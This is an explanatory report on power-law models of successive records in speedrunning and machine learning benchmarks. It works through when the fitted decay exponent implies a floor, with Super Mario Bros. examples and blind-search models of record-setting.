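# Power-law models of benchmark records and when they predict that improvement stops

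## What a record series is and what a forecaster wants to know about it

A record is the best result so far on a fixed task, such as the fastest marathon, the quickest completion of a video game or the lowest error rate on a test for image classifiers. Successive records on one task form a sequence, in which the early improvements are usually large and the later ones small. A forecaster wants to know how the improvements will continue to shrink. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) proposed that the size of each improvement is a power of its place in the sequence. Depending on the exponent, records under this rule either settle at some positive value or keep falling toward zero.

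The 1985 video game *Super Mario Bros.* has one of the best documented sequences. Players compete to finish the game in the least time, and each attempt is called a speedrun. On 2 June 2026 a player known as LeKukie set a record of 4 minutes 54.365 seconds. His rival Niftski cut it to 4:54.332 in mid-August and to 4:54.299 on 31 October. Each improvement was 0.033 seconds, or two frames of the game's video. The fastest known run under the same rules takes 4:54.265 and is tool-assisted, meaning that someone scripted the button presses frame by frame instead of playing live. Velasco (2026) reported in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* that this left Niftski two frames to gain.

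A forecaster wants to know how large the next improvement in the sequence will be and when it will come. The size is unusually easy to forecast here, because it will be one frame or two unless somebody finds a new technique. The date is harder. On 11 August, Walker (2026), in *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*, reported that Kosmic, a former record holder, thought a perfect run might be only days away. A week later, TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026) also described the end as imminent, but allowed that a new strategy could still turn up. At the end of October the record was still two frames short of a perfect run.

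An older forecast went wrong in the same way. In 2018, Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* described the quest in its headline as "almost over", when the best tool-assisted run was about two seconds faster than the record. The record has since dropped by a little over two seconds, so the forecast was about right on how far it would fall, but the drop took more than eight years.

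### The terms, with numbers

A **record series** is the list of successive best results on one task. A community spreadsheet, *Super Mario Bros. Any% World Record History*, lists 41 records for the game, from 5:25 in June 2002 to 4:54.631 in September 2023. ("Any%" means that players may finish by any route.) The **record index**, t, is a record's position in the list, so t = 1 for 5:25, t = 2 for the next record, 5:17, and t = 41 for 4:54.631. The index counts only records, not years or failed attempts. Lower is better throughout this report, so an accuracy of 90% becomes an error rate of 10%.

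The **relative improvement** is the natural logarithm of the old record divided by the new one, log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁), where Rₜ is the record with index t. When a record falls from 5:25 to 5:17, or from 325 seconds to 317, the relative improvement is log(325/317) = 0.0249. The percentage cut is 2.46%, and the two measures are nearly equal for small steps like this one. They differ more for large steps, so halving a record is a cut of 50% but a relative improvement of 0.693. Using the logarithm instead of seconds puts a five-minute game and a two-hour game on one scale, and successive values add up. The 40 improvements in the spreadsheet sum to 0.098, which is log(325/294.631), the logarithm of the first record over the last.

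Error rates need a different scale because they always lie between 0 and 1. Erdil and Sevilla converted them to **log-odds**, log(p/(1-p)), which has no upper or lower limit. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the log-odds from -1.39 to -2.20, an improvement of 0.81. The scale treats both ends of the range alike, so a cut from 2% to 1% and a cut from 99% to 98% are each an improvement of 0.70.

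A **floor** is a positive value that the records approach but never pass. Zero doesn't count, because every time is above zero and a floor there wouldn't help a forecaster. For *Super Mario Bros.*, the obvious candidate is the tool-assisted time of 4:54.265. *The 4:55 barrier broken in Super Mario Bros* (2021), a report on the leaderboard site speedrun.com, gave this time for comparison when the record was 4:54.948. It is only a candidate, because it depends on the techniques people know.

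The **no-change baseline** is the forecast that the current record will stand. On 1 November 2026, this forecast was 4:54.299 for any later date.

### Why the no-change baseline is hard to beat

A record time can only fall or stay the same. If every player has a bad year, the average time gets worse but the record doesn't change. The baseline, which predicts that the current record will still stand on the chosen date, can therefore be too high but never too low. It seems easy to beat, since any forecaster knows which way to correct it.

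Most of the time, a record doesn't change. The 40 gaps between records in the *Super Mario Bros.* spreadsheet average 194 days. A forecaster who picked a random day between June 2002 and September 2023 and predicted no change over the next four weeks would have been exactly right more than 85% of the time. The misses would have been small, since the last 20 improvements averaged 0.15 seconds, or about 0.05% of the record. Any method that predicts a steady fall will be slightly wrong on nearly every day, but less wrong than a forecast of no change on the few days when the record falls.

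Even over a longer horizon, a method that ignores the shrinking of the steps can do worse than predicting no change. A forecaster on 6 September 2023 who extended the average of the last ten improvements (0.117 seconds, one every 178 days) for three years would have predicted six more records and a time of about 4:53.93, a third of a second faster than the tool-assisted run. The actual record on 6 September 2026 was 4:54.332, so the extrapolation missed by 0.40 seconds, while predicting no change would have missed by 0.30. This is one series and one starting date, but any forecast with a constant step eventually predicts a record below any floor that exists.

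For *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021), Jaime Sevilla collected 1,462 record runs in 22 categories across 15 games, where a category is one set of rules for one game. Most series showed diminishing returns, but his simple linear extrapolations predicted records in the near future no better than assuming that the record would not change.

### The record index and the calendar are different clocks

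Sevilla used video games for their data, though his larger interest was in scientific discovery and AI. Progress in machine learning shows up as records on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. These records are hard to pool because benchmarks use different measures, such as a game score, the share of tasks solved or the number of objects classified correctly. The histories are also short. Erdil and Sevilla put the longest at around 15 improvements, while *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research organisation where they did the work, puts it at around a dozen. Speedruns, by contrast, all use the same unit, many categories have 50 records or more, and speedrun.com makes the data public.

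In the discussion under Sevilla's post, a reader rescaled the series and plotted them against the number of records so far instead of the date, and the curves looked much alike. Sevilla redrew the plot with dates and found a far weaker correlation. He then regressed the records on their index. The fit was much better, and this time his forecasts of the last record in each category beat the baseline. He concluded that the date is a bad predictor.

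The *Super Mario Bros.* spreadsheet makes it easy to see why. The table splits its 40 improvements into four groups of ten.

| Records | Start and end | Total cut | Years taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st to 11th | 5:25.000 to 4:59.690 | 25.310 s | 8.5 |
| 11th to 21st | 4:59.690 to 4:57.627 | 2.063 s | 4.8 |
| 21st to 31st | 4:57.627 to 4:55.796 | 1.831 s | 3.0 |
| 31st to 41st | 4:55.796 to 4:54.631 | 1.165 s | 4.9 |

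By the index, every group of ten brought less than the one before. By the calendar, progress sped up in the third group: 0.61 seconds a year, against 0.43 in the second. Single steps show the same thing more starkly. In October 2016 the 25th record stood for two days before the 26th cut it by 0.316 seconds. The 26th then stood for 380 days, and the 27th cut it by 0.350. The two steps were about the same size, and the second wait was 190 times as long as the first. (The first row of the table deserves some caution, since the spreadsheet gives the earliest eight times only to the whole second.)

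Records often bunch together like this. *On the records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared record progressions across fields and found that improvement is burstier in sports and games than in many biological and technological processes, which tend to improve at a constant rate.

Sevilla guessed that the index does better because it stands in for effort. In this explanation, players come to a game in waves and set records when many people are playing, so the number of records roughly follows the total number of attempted runs. If so, the number of attempts would be a better variable, but it is hard to get. The totals on speedrun.com combine all categories of a game, and many players submit only their personal bests, so failed attempts go unrecorded.

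A curve plotted against the index estimates how much the next record will improve on the current one if somebody beats it, but not when that will happen. To predict what the record will be on 1 January, a forecaster also needs a model of the waiting times between records. The forecaster draws a waiting time, applies an improvement of the size expected at that index, and repeats until the date arrives. An error in either model carries over into the forecast.

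A year later, Sevilla still thought the problem was hard. In *Some research ideas in forecasting*, Sevilla (2022) suggested speedrunning, which mixes luck, improvement over time and scientific discovery, as an open project for other researchers. He later returned to it himself with Ege Erdil. Their 2023 paper splits the forecast into the timing and size of improvements, focuses mostly on size, and bases its power-law model on the regularity found with the index. Combined with a simple model of waiting times, the power-law model beat the no-change baseline when forecasting eight weeks ahead.

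### Slowing down and stopping

A forecaster can use a model of improvement sizes to predict next month's record, and also to judge whether the records would approach a limit above zero if improvements kept shrinking as they have so far.

A slowdown alone doesn't show whether a record is approaching zero or a floor above it. One commenter on Sevilla's 2021 post pointed out that a record completion time can only decrease and can never go below zero, so its curve has to flatten eventually, whatever the players do. In the invented series 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25, each cut is half the size of the one before, but the first series approaches zero and the second approaches 50.

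Relative improvements tell these two apart. In the first series they stay at 0.693, and in the second they shrink from 0.288 to 0.182 to 0.105. Unfortunately, shrinking relative improvements don't prove that there is a floor either, because they can shrink slowly enough that their sum still grows without limit, and then the records still go to zero. What matters is how fast they shrink, and in the power-law model the border lies at an exponent of -1. (Nobody expects to finish a video game in no time at all. A series without a floor in the model is one whose trend so far, if it continued, would carry it below any positive value you care to name.)

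The question for the rest of the report is whether a series that slows down also stops, and whether we can tell from its past records. There are reasons to doubt that we can, even before fitting anything. In 2021, Sevilla noticed that some of his series did not slow down smoothly. A long stretch of diminishing returns would end in a sudden burst of progress, presumably because someone had discovered a new technique, and then the slowing began again. Such a change of pace is called a **trend break**, and a floor estimated just before one may no longer hold afterwards. Berdahl and colleagues raised a broader worry from their study of elite marathon running, where they found that the records alone can hide much of the structure of the process that produces them.

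A forecaster can check an estimate for *Super Mario Bros.* against a tool-assisted time, but may have just a dozen records for a machine learning benchmark and no comparable reference.

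## How an improvement rate gives a record curve, and why -1 is the dividing exponent

In the power-law model two numbers fix a record series once its first record is known. The **step scale**, A, is the size of the first improvement, and the **decay exponent**, β, sets how quickly the later ones shrink. The relative improvement from record t to the next is

log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = A t^β

If A = 0.1, the first improvement is 0.1, a cut of about 9.5%. With β = -1, the second improvement is 0.05, the third 0.033 and the hundredth 0.001. The hundredth is 0.01 with β = -0.5 and 0.0001 with β = -1.5.

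Erdil and Sevilla take the logarithm of both sides of this rule and write it as log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β log t, where A = e^α. This form is easier to fit because the power law becomes a straight line with slope β and intercept α.

The "power law" in the model's name describes the improvements. Adding these up gives the record curve, which is usually not a power law.

### Adding up the steps

Relative improvements add, so the total fall from the first record to record t, measured in logarithms, is A times the sum 1 + 2^β + 3^β + … + (t-1)^β. For most values of β this sum has no tidy formula. In an appendix, Erdil and Sevilla get round the problem by treating the record index as a continuous quantity, as if there could be a record number 2.7. The left side of the rule is the drop in log R when the index rises by one, and on a continuous index that drop becomes a slope:

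d(log R)/dt = -A t^β

The integral of t^β is t^(β+1)/(β+1), so integrating from 1 to t gives the record curve:

log Rₜ = log R₁ - A (t^(β+1) - 1)/(β+1)

At β = -1 the fraction is zero over zero, and the formula seems to break. It has a perfectly good limit, though. With t = 100 and β = -1.001 the fraction is 4.595, and as β closes in on -1 it approaches log 100, which is 4.605. In general the limit is log t, so log Rₜ = log R₁ - A log t, or

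Rₜ = R₁ t^(-A)

This is the only case in which the record is itself a pure power of its index. (Someone who plots the records against their index on two logarithmic axes and sees a straight line is therefore looking at β = -1, whatever its slope. The slope is -A.)

The table applies these formulas to a series that starts at R₁ = 100 with A = 0.1.

| β | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 | Limit |
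| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -1.5 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| -1 | 79.4 | 63.1 | 50.1 | 25.1 | 0 |
| -0.5 | 64.9 | 16.5 | 0.22 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 40.7 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0 |

In the bottom row, each record is a constant 9.5% below the last, so the records fall exponentially. The series 100, 50, 25, 12.5 from the previous section also falls exponentially, with A = 0.693.

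The rows for 0 and -1 correspond to the two curves in a long debate among psychologists about whether practice speeds people up along an exponential curve or a power curve. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two by their relative learning rate, which is the current rate of improvement divided by the improvement still possible. This rate is constant on an exponential curve and falls as 1/N on a power curve, where N is the number of practice trials. If the best possible time is zero, the improvement still possible is the whole current time, so the relative learning rate equals the relative improvement. The exponential curve then matches β = 0 and the power curve matches β = -1, with practice trials in place of records.

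### Why the border is at -1

The improvements shrink in the first three rows of the table, but the records stop short of zero only in the first. We can see why by grouping the steps by doublings of the index (from record 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on). Each group has twice as many steps as the one before, and each step is about 2^β times the size of its counterpart in the previous group. Each group therefore contributes about 2 × 2^β, or 2^(β+1), times as much total improvement as the previous one.

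With β = -1, each doubling has twice as many steps as the last, but they are half the size, so every doubling contributes the same amount. For A = 0.1, the integral gives 0.069 per doubling, which takes 6.7% off the record. Because the doublings continue indefinitely, the record eventually falls below any positive value. With β = -1.5 and the same A, each doubling contributes only 71% as much as the last. The contributions are 0.059, 0.041, 0.029 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.2. With β = -0.5, each doubling contributes 41% more than the last. In general, each doubling contributes 2^(β+1) times as much as the last, so the total is finite only when β is below -1.

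Erdil and Sevilla reach the same border through the **integral test**, a standard way of checking whether an endless sum of shrinking terms is finite. Draw each step as a rectangle one unit wide and t^β high. The curve t^β passes through the top left corner of each rectangle and drops away inside it, so the area under the curve is less than the area of the rectangles. It is not much less, because if you slide every rectangle one place to the left, the curve lies above all of them except the first. The sum and the integral can therefore never differ by more than the first rectangle, and if one is finite, so is the other. (When β is zero or more, nobody needs a test, since the steps don't shrink and their sum obviously has no limit.)

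The borderline sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, is called the harmonic series. Nicole Oresme proved in the fourteenth century that it grows without limit, using a grouping argument much like the one above. The growth is slow, and the first 20 terms add up to only 3.6.

### The floor, approximately and exactly

When β is below -1, t^(β+1) shrinks to zero as t grows, and the record curve levels off at

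floor = R₁ exp(A/(β+1))

Since β + 1 is negative here, the exponential is less than 1. For β = -1.5 and A = 0.1, the floor is 100 × exp(-0.2), or 81.9, as in the table. A larger first step lowers the floor, and so does an exponent closer to -1. At β = -1.1 the floor is 36.8, and at β = -1.01 it is 0.0045. The floor falls smoothly toward zero as β approaches -1 from below, so a series with an exponent just below -1 technically has a floor, but one too low to be useful for forecasting.

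The formula comes from the integral, and real records come in whole steps. The exact floor needs the endless sum 1 + 2^β + 3^β + …, which has a name. NIST's *Definition and Expansions*, a page in the US standards agency's reference work on mathematical functions, defines the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), as the sum of n^(-s) over n = 1, 2, 3, … whenever s is greater than 1. Setting s = -β gives

exact floor = R₁ exp(-A ζ(-β))

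and the condition that s exceeds 1 is the condition that β is below -1 again.

For β = -1.5 the exact floor depends on ζ(1.5), which is 2.612 (Wilson, 2002, *Decimal expansion of zeta(3/2)*). The integral gives 2 instead, which is why the table's floor of 81.9 is almost five points above the exact floor of 77.0. Most of the error comes from the first step, which is 0.1 by the rule but only 0.059 by the integral.

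The integral always puts the floor too high. The expansion of ζ(s) that NIST lists begins with 1/(s-1), which is the integral's value, followed by a constant of about 0.577 and further terms that vanish as s approaches 1. The gap between the sum and the integral grows from about 0.577 when s is near 1 toward 1 when decay is very steep. The exact floor is therefore 6% to 10% below the approximate one with A = 0.1, and 44% to 63% below it with A = 1. The integral gives the dividing exponent exactly, but its floor is a rough estimate, and a poor one when the first improvement was large.

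A forecaster with a long series can avoid most of this error by starting from the latest record instead of the first. The total improvement remaining after record t is approximately A t^(β+1) divided by -(β+1). This formula comes from an integral that is accurate when t is large. For β = -1.5, A = 0.1 and t = 100, the remaining improvement is 0.02, so the hundredth record is about 2% above the floor.

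The remaining improvement is also t/(-(β+1)) times the next step. In this example the next step is 0.0001, and 200 times that much improvement remains. With β = -1.1 the multiple would be 1,000. A record series can therefore be far from its floor even when its improvements are tiny.

### Error rates, and improvements that shrink exponentially

For error rates, Erdil and Sevilla apply the rule to the drop in log-odds from one record to the next, and the algebra is the same. If the exponent is below -1, the log-odds settle at a finite value, which corresponds to an error rate above zero. Machine learning researchers call this positive error floor an irreducible loss. If the exponent is -1 or above, the log-odds fall without limit and the error rate approaches zero.

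Suppose a benchmark's first result is an error rate of 20% and the first improvement is 0.8 in log-odds, which roughly halves the error. With β = -1.5 the integral gives an error floor of 4.8%, and the exact sum gives 3.0%. The steps here are eight times as large as in the table, and the approximation is correspondingly worse. With β = -0.5 there is no floor, and by the fourteenth record the error rate is already down to 0.3%. (At β = -1 the pure power of t is now the odds, p/(1-p), instead of the error rate. For small errors the two are nearly equal.)

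All of this assumes that improvements shrink as a power of t. They might instead shrink by a constant factor, q, at every step, so that the sizes run A, Aq, Aq² and so on. This is exponential decay of the *improvements*, which is easy to confuse with the exponential fall of the records at β = 0. The total is then A/(1-q), which is finite for every q below 1, and the floor is

R₁ exp(-A/(1-q))

With R₁ = 100 and A = 0.1, halving the improvement each time gives a floor of 81.9, and shrinking it by 10% each time gives 36.8. No value of q marks a border between stopping and not stopping, as β = -1 does for the power law. Choosing this form assumes that a floor exists, so the data can only be used to estimate its height. Erdil and Sevilla fitted both forms to machine learning benchmarks and could not determine which was right.

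Research on practice curves shows how exponential curves can be mistaken for a power law. According to Evans and colleagues, early researchers averaged their data over many people and found a power law. When Heathcote and others later fitted each person's data separately, the exponential worked better for most people. Averaging had produced the power law, because everyone contributes to the early gains but only the slow learners contribute to the late ones.

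The same could happen with records. If many series have improvements that decay as e^(-kt), with k spread evenly between 0 and 1, every one of them has a floor. But their average improvement at index t is (1 - e^(-t))/t, which is almost exactly 1/t after the first few records, so a curve fitted to that average would have β = -1 and no floor. Erdil and Sevilla's plot of 25 speedrun categories avoids this particular problem because they average the logarithms of the relative improvements. The logarithm of an exponential decay is a straight line in t, and so is the average of several such lines, so the averaged curve would not look like a power law.

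### Noise makes the average step larger than the typical one

Real improvements scatter widely around any smooth curve. Erdil and Sevilla's fitted model represents this scatter by adding a random term ε to α + β log t, drawn separately for each record from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Exponentiating both sides makes each improvement A t^β times e^ε. The factor e^ε has a lognormal distribution because its logarithm, ε, is normally distributed.

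Improvements vary widely in size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate the standard deviation at about 1, so 95% of improvements fall between roughly a seventh of the typical size and seven times it.

The lognormal factor has a median of 1, so half the improvements are larger than A t^β and half are smaller. Its mean is higher, at exp(σ²/2), because an improvement can exceed the median by several times its size but can't fall below zero. The fitted variances σ² are 0.80 for the first ten records of each speedrun category, 1.14 for the first fifty and 1.16 for the machine learning benchmarks, which make the mean improvement 1.5, 1.8 and 1.8 times the median.

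A fitted A describes the typical step, but a floor depends on the sum of many steps, and therefore on the average step. The floor formulas in Erdil and Sevilla's appendix are for a series without noise, so putting a fitted A and β straight into them gives a floor that is too high. In the example with β = -1.5, noise with σ² = 1.14 raises the expected total improvement from 0.26 to 0.46, and a series that falls by that total settles at 63 instead of 77.

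The floor also now varies from one run of the series to another. Across many runs, the total improvement would have a standard deviation of 0.28, and one standard deviation in either direction moves the floor from 63 to about 84 or about 47. About five sixths of this variance comes from the first step, because that step is the largest. A forecaster who has seen the early records would face much less uncertainty than this if A and β were known, but in practice they never are.

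The dividing exponent is still -1. Multiplying every average step by 1.8 can't make a finite total infinite, so a series with β below -1 still has a floor. At β = -1, a run of small steps can't stop a series that would otherwise have kept improving, because the variances of the steps shrink as 1/t² and have a finite sum. The random part of the total therefore converges while the average part keeps growing. Series with β above -1 also keep improving, because their steps are larger still.

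The argument holds only if the noise is independent from one record to the next and its spread doesn't grow. A trend break isn't noise of this kind, because it can change A or β for many records in a row.

### How slowly a record can keep falling

In the table's example with β = -1, the record halves from 100 to 50 after about a thousand records and halves again, to 25, after about a million. It reaches 1 at record number 10²⁰. With β = -0.5, it reaches 1 at record number 577. Neither series has a floor, but the β = -1 series behaves as if it had one on any scale a person could observe.

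When β is slightly below -1, the record also stays far from its floor for a long time. With β = -1.1 and A = 0.1, the record is 69.1 at t = 100, compared with 63.1 for β = -1. After a million records it has fallen to 47.3, still more than ten points above its floor of 36.8. Which side of -1 such a series is on makes little difference to any forecast that could be checked within a lifetime. This is the usual situation for speedruns, because Erdil and Sevilla's estimates of β for them cluster close to -1.

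*Super Mario Bros.* gives a sense of scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its records follow β = -1. The fall over the spreadsheet's 41 records then requires A to be about 0.026. On that curve a four-minute run arrives at around record 97,000. At the series' average pace so far, it would take more than 50,000 years. (The exact sum makes the wait about three times as long.)

The same curve passes the best tool-assisted time at the 43rd record, only two records after the spreadsheet ends. The model's lack of a floor is therefore almost no evidence that a four-minute run is possible, and the limit that players worry about is a third of a second away. A power law fitted to the sizes of past improvements reflects that limit only if the limit has already begun to shrink them.

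## Models of search that could produce the decay

The power law describes how improvements shrink but does not explain why. An explanation would help a forecaster, because a floor derived from a process people understand deserves more trust than one derived by extending a curve. The simplest candidate is blind search, in which every attempt at the task is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of results. Records still fall in this model, even though nobody learns anything. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, derived formulas showing that athletic records would keep improving even if the athletes' abilities never changed.

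### The wait for the next record

The nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n results is equally likely to be the lowest. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for any continuous distribution, since ties then don't happen. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about log n + 0.577. This gives an average of 7.5 records in a thousand attempts and 14.4 in a million.

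So each further record takes about e (2.718) times as many attempts as the last. In Erdil and Sevilla's example, a record in the best 10% of the distribution takes ten attempts on average to beat. The new record lands, on average, in the best 5%, and beating that takes twenty. The new record's percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the old one, so it equals the old percentile times a random number between 0 and 1. That number averages 1/2, which gives the doubling in the example, but the effect of many multiplications depends on the average of its natural logarithm, which is -1. The percentile therefore shrinks by a factor of e per record in the long run.

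Their proof starts by replacing every result with its percentile, which doesn't change which attempts are records. After a record on attempt N, the next k attempts all fail to beat it if the best of the first N + k results is among the first N, which has probability N/(N + k). From this they calculate the average logarithm of the ratio of the next record's attempt number to N. For large N, this average is the integral of log(1+x)/(1+x)² from zero to infinity, which equals 1. The logarithm of the ith record's attempt number is a sum of these log ratios, so it grows like i. The log ratios are almost independent, so the random error in their sum grows only like the square root of i, and the ith root of the attempt number converges to e.

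The factor e comes from an average of logarithms and is a poor forecast of any single wait. If a record falls on attempt 1,000, there is a 50% chance of another within the next 1,000 attempts and a 10% chance that it takes more than 9,000. The mean wait is infinite, because the chance of waiting more than k attempts after a record on attempt N is N/(N + k), which shrinks so slowly as k grows that its sum diverges. The timing of the previous record is easier to estimate. It came, on average, at around attempt 500, and Krug remarks that records are in this sense predictable only with hindsight.

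### Reading the exponent as a tail

The timing of records doesn't depend on the distribution, but their sizes do. Let Q(p) be the result that a fraction p of attempts would beat. After n attempts the record is near Q(1/n), and since t is near log n, record t is near Q(e^(-t)). Erdil and Sevilla put this into their rule for relative improvements and solve for Q. Writing L for log(1/p), they get

Q(p) ≈ Q(1/e) exp(-A (L^(β+1) - 1)/(β+1))

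This is the record curve from the previous section with L in place of t. L measures how rare a result is. It is 6.9 for a result that occurs once in a thousand attempts and 13.8 for one that occurs once in a million.

With β = 0, Q(p) is proportional to p^A. Inverting Q shows that the chance of a result below x is proportional to x^(1/A), a power-law tail that extends to zero. If A = 0.1, results below x/2 are 1,024 times as rare as results below x, whatever the value of x.

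With β = -1, Q(p) is proportional to L^(-A), and the chance of a result below x is exp(-(x/s)^(-1/A)), where s is Q(1/e). The logarithm of such a result follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extremes, with a very thin lower tail. If A = 0.1, halving the time now multiplies L by 1,024. One attempt in e would beat a time of s, where L = 1, but only one in e^1024 would beat half that time.

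When β is below -1, Q(p) levels off at a positive floor, as the record curve does. This floor is the best possible result in the distribution.

A power law with β below -1 implies an unusual floor, with far fewer results near it than in an ordinary bounded distribution. If times are spread evenly between 50 and 100, for example, the record after n attempts is about 50 + 50/n. The distance to the floor therefore shrinks by a factor of e with each record, and the improvements shrink exponentially. The same happens, with a different factor, whenever the chance of landing within some distance of the floor is a power of that distance. Under a power law with β = -1.5 and A = 0.1, by contrast, about one attempt in 10^175 comes within 1% of the floor. If attempts are independent draws and the task has a hard floor of the ordinary kind, the right model is the exponential decay that Erdil and Sevilla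 fitted as an alternative, not a power law with a steep exponent.

Economists have worked out the same correspondence for the highest productivity instead of the lowest time. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proves that if you take the best of K draws and multiply the chance that a new draw beats it by K, the product converges to a fixed distribution with mean 1 as K grows. The shape of the tail therefore determines how fast the best result improves, and Jones derives that rate for a range of distributions. Treating speed (one over the time) as productivity converts his results into decay exponents.

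| Distribution of speeds | Best speed in n attempts grows like | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto | a power of n | 0 |
| Lognormal | the exponential of √(log n) | -0.5 |
| Normal or exponential | a power of log n | -1 |
| Gompertz | log(log n) | below -1, drifting up toward it |

In the lognormal row, the steps come from results whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, which gives β = -0.5. An error rate whose log-odds follow a normal distribution gives the same exponent. Erdil and Sevilla estimate roughly this value for machine learning benchmarks, so blind search could produce their exponent without an unusual distribution.

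The row for the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model life expectancy, is more troubling. Its improvements shrink like 1/(t log t), slightly faster than 1/t, but their sum still grows without limit. The slope on logarithmic axes is about -1.43 at the tenth record and -1.26 at the fiftieth. Because these slopes are steeper than -1, a power law fitted to fifty such records would predict a floor that doesn't exist.

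### Counting attempts instead of records

Setting t near log n, where n is the number of attempts, expresses any of these curves in terms of attempts instead of records. The record then falls as n^(-A) when β = 0 and as (log n)^(-A) when β = -1. If A = 0.1, halving the record when β = 0 takes 1,024 times as many attempts. When β = -1, going from 100 to 50 takes about a thousand records, as before, which requires a number of attempts with about 445 digits.

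Neither conversion changes the floor, as long as the number of records grows without bound. Counting attempts or days instead of records changes when each value is reached, but not the values or their order.

That condition can fail if players abandon a game or attempts get worse. Krug gives an example in which results follow an exponential distribution whose average grows faster than linearly with the number of attempts. The expected number of records is then finite, even if attempts never stop. The last record stands forever, but it isn't a floor, because better results were always possible.

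### Real records come too quickly

If people make attempts at a constant rate, each gap between records should be about e times as long as the last. Erdil and Sevilla find instead that the gaps in speedruns and machine learning benchmarks are roughly constant, or at most grow slowly and linearly. They consider the mismatch too obvious to need a statistical test.

If attempts at *Super Mario Bros.* were independent draws from a fixed distribution, ten more records should take about 22,000 times as many attempts. The first ten improvements in the community spreadsheet took 8.5 years, so at a constant rate of attempts the next ten should have taken about 190,000 years, but they took 4.8 years.

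More players joined over the years, of course, but not nearly enough. Blind search needs around 4 × 10^17 attempts to produce 41 records on average. At five minutes each, the whole population of the world would have to play without a break for more than 400 years. (Players abandon many runs in the first few seconds. At five seconds an attempt, the total is still 57 billion years of play.)

Olympic records pose a milder version of the same problem. Krug describes a model by Yang in which the number of competitors grows by a constant factor a between Games. The chance of a record at each Games then settles at (a-1)/a instead of falling toward zero. Yang estimated a at about 1.08, which gives about 7%, and concluded that population growth was too slow to explain how often Olympic records fell.

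Blind search predicts results better over short periods with a stable group of competitors. Gembris and colleagues took the winning results at the German athletics championships from 1973 to 1984, assumed that nothing would change, and predicted the best result of the following twelve years in 22 events. Only four results fell clearly outside the predicted range, all of them better than predicted. The method failed in 11 of 19 events when applied to the world's best annual results. Gembris and colleagues attribute trends in results partly to growing numbers of athletes, which they treat as equivalent to compressing the time axis.

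### When the number of attempts explodes

The theory can still produce a steady flow of records if the number of attempts grows exponentially. Kortum (1997) used this idea in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly flat for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply. In the model, researchers draw new techniques from a fixed distribution, and a technique earns a patent if it beats every earlier one for the same product, so each patent is a record. After n techniques have been tried for a product, the next has about a 1/n chance of setting a record, so the flow of patents is proportional to new research divided by all past research. If research grows by 4% a year, that ratio settles near 4%, and each product gets a new record about every 25 years.

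This holds for any continuous distribution. Steady productivity growth also requires each patent to bring the same percentage gain on average. In the working paper behind the article, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution makes the size of a step independent of the level already reached. In the terms used here, Kortum's economy has β = 0.

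Jones was uncomfortable assuming such a heavy tail and proposed a different source of attempts. In this model, ideas are recipes, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes because each ingredient is either in or out. Every new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so adds about 0.69 records. Erdil and Sevilla summarise the model as one with a constant average time between records, which would be right if ingredients arrived at a steady rate. In Jones's version, however, the number of ingredients grows exponentially, and the rate of new records grows with it. Productivity can therefore still rise exponentially over time even if the steps shrink as they do at β = -1.

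Jones tests the two models against patent counts. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But by 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones interprets the rise as support for thin tails, but acknowledges that changes in patent law may have altered what a patent represents.

Speedrun records arrive at a roughly steady rate, as in Kortum's model, but the improvements shrink, as in Jones's, so neither model fits them. A modeller can produce this combination by drawing an exponentially growing number of attempts from a thin-tailed distribution. Erdil and Sevilla object to letting the modeller choose both the tail and the sampling rate. With that freedom, a modeller can reproduce any series of falling records, so a good fit explains very little.

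The objection is right about timing, except where somebody has measured effort independently, as Kortum did with research employment and as one can partly do for the NanoGPT training contest. It matters less for the sizes of the steps, because the sampling rate doesn't affect them. In a search with a smooth tail, L rises at each record by a random amount. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews the classical result that this amount follows an exponential distribution, here with mean 1, whatever distribution the attempts come from. The improvement is roughly A L^β times that amount, so its logarithm should scatter around the trend with a variance of at least 1.64. Erdil and Sevilla's fitted variances run from 0.80 to 1.16, so real improvements vary less in size than blind search would produce. Rounding may account for some of the difference, since nearly a tenth of the steps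 should be less than a tenth of the average size, and a clock that counts frames or whole seconds hides the smallest ones.

### Attempts that improve, and tasks that come apart

Records can also arrive steadily without rapid growth in the number of attempts. In a model by Ballerini and Resnick that Krug reviews, the distribution shifts by a fixed amount per attempt, as it would if competitors kept getting better. The chance that an attempt sets a record then approaches a constant. This is surely closer to speedrunning, where players practise and copy each other's techniques. It also means that β is no longer tied to the tail of the distribution. If the records mostly follow the drift, a shrinking step means that people are learning more slowly, and a floor in the fitted curve is an estimate, from today's data, of where the learning will end.

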